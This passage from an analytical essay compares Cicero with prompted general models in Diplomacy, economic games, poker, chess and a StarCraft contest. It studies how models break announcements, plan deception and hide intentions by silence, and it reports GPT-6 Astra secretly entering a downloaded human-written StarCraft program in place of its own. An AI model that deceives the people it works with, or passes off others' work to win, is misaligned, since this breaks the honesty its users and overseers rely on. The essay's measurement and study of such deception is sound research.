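| Announcement matches plan? | Action matches announcement? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Honest |
| No | Yes | Planned to deceive, then kept its word |
| Yes | No | Impulsive deviation |
| No | No | Premeditated deception |

The third row includes sincere changes of plan, and the fourth describes a lie that ends in a broken promise. The premeditation rate is the share of broken announcements that already differed from the player's private plan. In games with two options, a player who breaks such an announcement must be taking the planned action. In games with six options, the player could take an action that was neither announced nor planned. The text excludes these cases from premeditation, but the published formula includes them.

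How often the same model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Game with a low rate | Game with a high rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Weakest Link, 15.3% | Diner's Dilemma, 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Weakest Link, 0% | Volunteer's Dilemma, 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tragedy of the Commons, 10.2% | El Farol Bar, 98.6% |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so players gain little by misleading the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally, and each does better by ordering the expensive dish while the others order the cheap one. These figures are for groups of five players that were all the same model.

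Where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the cases were premeditated. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% of its broken announcements there were premeditated. In most of the other cases, it apparently decided to deviate after reading what the others had announced. An observer who saw only announcements and actions could not have told premeditated deviations from those decided later.

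The models' behavior also changed with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude player broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did so in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, although they were no more cooperative than before. A Diplomacy player who openly announces an attack is likewise honest without being cooperative.

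The high premeditation rates may partly reflect the experiment's design. The planning prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which implies that the two could differ, and it includes an instruction to maximize the model's own outcome. The model then receives its private plan again before acting, which may make it more likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

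A follow-up tested whether the pattern depended on the design. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.4 gather resources in a simulated settlement, with free conversation and no mention of deception or strategy. Players with fully shared goals were deceptive in 28.65% of their messages, and impulsive rounds outnumbered premeditated ones by about four to one. Among competing players, the ratio was reversed. Between 61% and 93% of the premeditated rounds contained no deceptive messages, because the players had planned to withhold information.

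Diplomacy players can also conceal their intentions by staying silent. Cicero often stopped writing to players it was about to attack, and a count of false messages or broken promises would miss this. A model could send few false messages and break few promises, yet still regularly keep its plans from its allies.

### Does lying win games?

The makers of AI Diplomacy initially suggested that lying and success go together. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* says in its subtitle that the best models learned to lie and betray. In a launch post, Every's team described OpenAI's o3 as a master manipulator that won by lying, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These observations come from games among 18 models and do not include rates of lying to compare with results.

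The September 2026 chart that showed GPT-6 Astra far ahead in Diplomacy skill also related skill to lying. Without the chart's data and methods, readers cannot tell what counted as a lie or whether stronger models simply made more promises, so the chart is not evidence of a link between skill and lying.

Duffy and colleagues' data do not suggest a simple relationship between honesty and game score. Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest game scores of the four models, 40.6 and 39.5, but Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and Gemini the fewest. Four models are too few to rule out a relationship, and the study measured broken promises instead of lies.

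*When Agents Lie* reports that two groups of players in the Diner's Dilemma broke their announcements almost equally often but scored very differently. GPT-5.2 players broke 96.7% of their announcements and earned 2.00 points per round, because they all ordered the expensive dish. Llama players broke 98.4% but earned 2.99, because they announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so their false announcements did no harm.

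Deception more clearly raised scores when models with different habits played together. A single Llama player earned 0.02 points per round among four Claude players when it announced first, while the Claude players averaged 2.62. It earned 0.82 among four GPT-5.2 players, who averaged 2.37. Llama tended to treat announcements as commitments and cooperate, while the others ordered the expensive dish. The gap lasted for all ten rounds and was wider when Llama announced last, after seeing the other announcements. In most of the other games, the differences were small.

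Whether a player gains from deception depends on whether anyone believes it and whether the victims can respond. For example, the formal-contract agents that Kramár and colleagues studied gained a lot by breaking contracts until most of the other players started to punish them for it. In Diplomacy, a lie late in the game can be worth more than an early one because the victim has less time to retaliate, and an average rate of lying does not show when the lies were told.

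### Honesty by construction and honesty by disposition

Cicero's designers tried to build honesty into it by tying each message to the orders its planner had chosen. In a prompted model, honesty has to come from a general disposition to be truthful, acquired in training, or from an instruction in the prompt.

The claim that Cicero's messages match its planned orders is easier to check because it is narrow. Software can log the orders Cicero chose and confirm that its dialogue model received the same ones. Experts can then judge whether the messages match those orders. Cicero also submits its latest planned orders at the deadline, whereas a prompted model may ignore the plan it wrote down.

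The narrow claim also doesn't cover falsehoods that Cicero's design could not prevent, such as the story about the girlfriend or a baseless explanation for an attack. A reliably truthful model would avoid both, and would also tell the truth about what third parties had said and what it planned for next year. Claude Opus 4's reported refusal to betray anyone suggests that a disposition can affect play even when it puts the model at a disadvantage.

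But researchers have to test a model's disposition in many situations, because they can't confirm it by inspecting one component. Good behavior in one situation may not carry over to the next. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company, never acted against its announcements in Weakest Link but did so in most rounds of the Volunteer's Dilemma. An instruction to be honest also competes with the instruction to win. Researchers could test the honesty instruction's effect by replaying the same Diplomacy turns with and without it, recording the planned orders before each message, and counting both false statements and undisclosed attacks.

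*Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes another check, which does not need access to the sender's plan. It flags proposals in which deception is likely, using a model from Cicero that estimates the value of positions. A proposal is suspect if the sender would gain by misleading the recipient and the recipient would lose. This check could work on messages from Cicero, a prompted model or a person. However, it detects only opportunities for deception, so it may flag an honest ally's proposal because a dishonest ally could exploit it.

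### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

At first sight, Cicero looks far more honest than prompted models, since its rate of detected broken promises was 0.8% and theirs were between 35.2% and 51.2%. But these are percentages of different things:

| Players | Rate | Percentage of | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, writing to people | 0.8% | All messages | Orders that did not match a detected promise |
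| Four prompted models in Diplomacy | 35.2–51.2% | Identified promises | Promises that GPT-4o judged to be broken |
| Three models in economic games | 0–98.6% | Required announcements | Actions that differed from the announcement |
| GPT-5.4 in the settlement | 19.31–28.65% | Messages | Messages classified as deceptive |

Most Diplomacy messages do not promise a particular order. If one in ten of Cicero's messages to people contained a promise that the program could check, 0.8% of messages would be 8% of promises. If only one in 50 did, the same 0.8% would be 40% of promises, which is within the range of the prompted models. Both detection methods also make mistakes, and only about half of the broken promises flagged in the human games were real.

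The opponents and incentives differed as well. Cicero played against people and other copies of Cicero, while the prompted models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark faced a small language model that seldom punished anyone. In the economic games, every player had to make an announcement every round, with no option to stay silent.

A fair comparison would have Cicero and a prompted model play the same countries against the same opponents. The software would record each player's planned orders just before every message, and people who did not know which player wrote the messages would mark the promises in them. Researchers could report separately how many promises contradicted the plan when made, how many the player later abandoned, and how many failed because of a faulty order. They would also need to count the attacks that a player planned while saying nothing to the victim.

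## Whether general models have replaced specialized game agents

General-purpose language models can now play a full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiation, with only a prompt and some supporting software. This could make specialized agents such as Cicero obsolete in four senses:

| Sense | Specialized agents are obsolete if |
|---|---|
| Strength | general models play better |
| Cost | general models play equally well for less money |
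| Research method | researchers learn more by prompting general models than by building agents |
| Special properties | general models also offer features such as plans that software can check |

A program can be obsolete as a player and still be useful for other purposes. Slumbot won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018 and has since lost heavily to a newer program, but researchers still use it as a benchmark because it is open to the public. DipNet plays Diplomacy badly, but it predicted human orders far better than GPT-6 Sol did.

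A general model that overtook Cicero might still be weaker than a specialized agent that could be built today. Cicero dates from 2022, and nobody appears to have published a stronger specialized agent for Diplomacy with negotiation since. Chess and poker allow a more informative comparison between general models and specialized agents because developers have kept improving the specialized programs.

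### The case for replacement

One argument for replacement is that general models get better at games without anyone working on those games. Poker provides the clearest figures. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had language models play 5,000 hands each of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a dedicated program. They measured results in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per 100 hands, adjusted for luck:

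| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI | Cost per hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 ± 3.9 | $0.06 |
| Slumbot, in a 2022 match | −19.4 ± 4.1 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | $0.01 |
| A player who always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 | |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | $0.08 |

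Every language model lost, but GPT-5.3 lost far less than GPT-4, which was released less than three years earlier. GPT-4 lost more than it would have by folding every hand, while GPT-5.3 lost about as much as Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 competition, had. This comparison is rough because GPT-5.3 and Slumbot did not play each other. It suggests that general models have caught up with Slumbot but not with the best dedicated program of 2026.

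Outsiders can't confirm that the developers of general models did no work on poker. Training text includes poker books and analysis, and some developers now train their models on games, including Diplomacy. The benchmark also misses weaknesses that only an adaptive opponent would exploit, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents. For example, before the first shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an attentive opponent could have folded whenever it did.

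General models also negotiate fluently without being fine-tuned for the game. Meta's researchers fine-tuned Cicero's dialogue model on nearly 13 million messages and still had to discard about half of its messages as possible nonsense. A developer who starts with a current general model can skip most of that work.

Almost all current models write fluently, but their results vary widely in games that depend on talking. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes about 31,500 games of Werewolf, in which six villagers try to identify two secret werewolves through discussion. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best, while GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the seer, a villager who has secret information and must share it without attracting suspicion. Fluency is therefore not enough to play these games well, and in Cicero's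 case planning seems to have contributed more than conversation.

The third argument is that general models transfer across games. A chess program cannot play poker at all, whereas a language model needs only a new prompt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' results show how well the same ten models did against one another in both games. The chess ratings are relative to the weakest model, which is set at 0:

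| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 |

The models' chess and poker rankings have a correlation of only 0.16. The best chess player lost money at poker, and Claude Opus 4.5, one of the weakest at chess, made a good profit. Any of these models can take part in a new game such as Diplomacy, but its rank in chess or poker is poor evidence of how well it will play.

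### The case against replacement

Defenders of specialized agents can point to explicit search. Kelly (2026) explains in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the chess program Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second, while language models rely on recognizing patterns. According to a Claude-written summary of ChessBench results in the blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), the best language model in July 2026 had a rating of 1149, about the level of a casual player. Grandmasters start at around 2500, and Stockfish is stronger than any of them. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1149 would score about one point in 2,400 games against a player rated 2500.

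The course of the games also fits this explanation. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to assess games between language models, the players were about even in the opening, where memorized moves are most useful, and gaps appeared in the middle of the game. More written reasoning may not substitute well for search, either. In the poker test, GPT-5.3 cost 3.6 times as much with extra high reasoning as with high reasoning, and the gain was well within the margin of error.

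Search helps less in Diplomacy than in chess. Cicero and Diplodocus look only one turn ahead, so a general model is at less of a disadvantage against them than against the chess engine Stockfish.

Specialized agents also have calibrated models of their opponents, which matter more in Diplomacy than in two-player poker. GTO Wizard AI beats every language model at poker without modeling its opponent, but DORA's poor results with people show that a Diplomacy agent can play badly if it doesn't model how people play.

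Cicero's predictions are based on past players on one website, so they may be wrong for language models or for people whose style has changed. A general model can instead read the record of the particular opponent it faces. The poker games in Game Arena were designed to encourage this. Models played in blocks of 100 hands, with the full history in the prompt and both players' cards revealed after every hand. But the researchers did not run the same games without the history, so the results don't show how much the models learned from it.

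Specialized agents also have the advantage of choosing only from orders the rules allow. According to jonathan, even the best language model on ChessBench forfeits up to 8.5% of its games through illegal moves, and some other leading models forfeit about a third. Giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. If a model with this 73% rate got four attempts per move, as in Game Arena, and the attempts were independent, it would fail on only 0.5% of its moves, but over 40 moves it would still forfeit about one game in five.

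Software can prevent a general model from choosing illegal moves, but errors in reading the position are harder to prevent. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its poker hands, mistaking cards of different suits for cards of the same suit or the reverse. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but reasoned as if it held a king and a queen. A move based on such a mistake can still be legal. Specialized agents receive the position as exact data, so they do not have to reconstruct it from text.

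### What each kind of player costs

Specialized agents usually cost much more to build than prompted models but less per game. In chess, for example, Stockfish is free and runs on an ordinary computer. The poker program Libratus needed more than 15 million core-hours to reach superhuman strength. At three cents per core-hour, that would cost $450,000, enough to pay for about two million hands by GPT-5.3. For an experiment with a few thousand hands, the general model is far cheaper, though also much weaker.

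Cicero may not fit the pattern, because it was also expensive to run. There appears to be no published dollar figure for its training or its games. Each league game used seven machines for up to two hours, or up to 14 machine-hours. A benchmark game with o3 cost Duffy and colleagues $12.50, and a game with a small model can cost about $1. A two-hour Cicero game would cost less than the o3 game only if each machine cost less than about 90 cents an hour, which is unlikely for machines with powerful graphics processors. o3's games could also run until the game year 1925, while Cicero's ended by 1908.

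This comparison favors prompted models, but it excludes the cost of training the general model, which its developer spreads over all its users. It also doesn't account for playing strength, because nobody knows whether o3 plays as well as Cicero. Prompted models are clearly the cheapest way to get a complete game of Diplomacy, but whether they are the cheapest for a given level of play is an open question.

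Labor costs are harder to estimate. The Cicero paper lists 26 individual authors, and Duffy and colleagues' paper lists seven. Author count is a crude measure, but it suggests that Cicero took more labor, perhaps partly because Duffy and colleagues built on an existing game engine.

Speed can matter as much as money. GPT-5.4 took 636 hours to play 5,000 poker hands, or almost eight minutes per hand. A model that took that long over a turn in Cicero's league would miss the deadline, because each turn lasted five minutes.

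For a developer who needs many games, specializing a small general model may also cost less overall than prompting a large one. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess and brought its performance close to that of much larger reasoning models. DipLLM similarly used a small model, which chose better Diplomacy orders than larger models did.

### Specialized agents as research tools

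Researchers who want to study how language models negotiate, cooperate or deceive gain little from building another Cicero, because its results would not show how a general-purpose assistant behaves. With prompted general-purpose models, they can also replace one model with another in an afternoon, or change a sentence in the prompt and replay a single turn using little compute.

Prompting has become the easier way to begin a study, but specialized agents are still useful for other questions, and some of the best measurement tools still come from specialized training. Cicero's records show what it planned when it wrote each message, so researchers can study the link between plans and words more directly than in a model that only writes about its plans. Projects such as DipLLM and *Should I Trust You?* have also reused parts of specialized agents.

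### The StarCraft contest

In StarSkirmish, a fan-made contest in the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*, each language model has an hour to write a C++ program that plays the game in its place. The programs then play one another and some human-made ones (Kotzer, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were the two leading models.

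On October 2, 2026, GPT-6 Astra's StarCraft program was losing to human-made opponents. The model downloaded Stardust, a highly ranked program that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and entered it instead. The organizer, Kai McPheeters, restored the model's earlier code and let it continue. A few hours later, McPheeters said the model could now beat top-tier programs. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) adds that two days later he asked whether GPT-6 Astra could avoid losing 1,000 games to none, and reported that it could not. The article does not name the opponent, so the two statements may concern different programs.

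The headlines attribute the switch to frustration, but neither article includes the model's reasoning. The evidence is a few social media posts, without a full table of results. Still, it suggests that an hour of work by a leading general model did not reliably produce a program as good as the best human-written ones. More time might have changed the outcome.

A win for GPT-6 Astra would not have made specialized programs obsolete, because its entry was also a specialized program. The model was competing with the people who write such programs, so a win would have shown only that developers no longer needed human experts to build them.

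### When a general model uses a planner

A general model can also be combined with a planner or with expert rules. Such hybrids differ mainly in where their knowledge of the game comes from:

| Arrangement | Source of the game knowledge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls an existing planner | The people who built the planner | ToolPoker, which consults a poker solver |
| Software gives the model expert rules | The experts, plus the model | PokerSkill |
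| The model writes a program that plays | The model | The StarCraft contest |

PokerSkill shows how much the source matters. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, describe software that analyzes each poker hand and adds the relevant expert advice to the prompt. If the model has bet twice and the opponent has called twice and then checked, for example, the advice is that the opponent probably has no very strong hand, since a player with one would usually have raised earlier. Experienced players among the researchers wrote advice for about 60 such betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. The software also limits the model to reasonable actions. Against GTO Wizard AI, the advice helped every model:

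| Model | Without the rules | With the rules | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 12.4 |

The paper describes PokerSkill as free of training and solvers, which is true of the running system because nobody adjusted the models' parameters and the software consults no solver during play. But experts who had learned from solvers wrote its rules. The rules improved each model's results by at least 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, while the three models differed by only 3.0 once they had the rules, so adding the rules made more difference than choosing a better model among these three. PokerSkill is a prompted player by the usual definition, but much of its skill comes from specialization. Its rules are much more specialized than the few pages of general coaching in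 Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy prompts.

A general model that writes its own planner is a better candidate for replacing specialized agents. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, had language models write poker programs and refine them in five stages. Claude 4 Sonnet's program did best. The programs played one another in six-player games, so the ranking compares the models as programmers and does not show whether any of the programs matched the best dedicated poker programs.

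No published experiment appears to have tested whether a general model can write its own planner for Diplomacy. The rules engine is public, so a current model could probably write a search that tests orders against it. Predicting the other players would be harder. If the planner learned only from games against itself, it could develop private conventions, as DORA did. To avoid this, it would need either records of human games or predictions from the language model, and GPT-6 Sol predicted human orders poorly, at least without a map and a list of legal orders.

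Such a hybrid could also provide checkable plans, as Cicero does, whether a person or a model wrote its planner. But anyone testing it would need to inspect its code, because Meta has published Cicero's code and a general model could copy it, as GPT-6 Astra copied Stardust. If a general model won at Diplomacy that way, the win would be stronger evidence of Cicero's ability than of the general model's.
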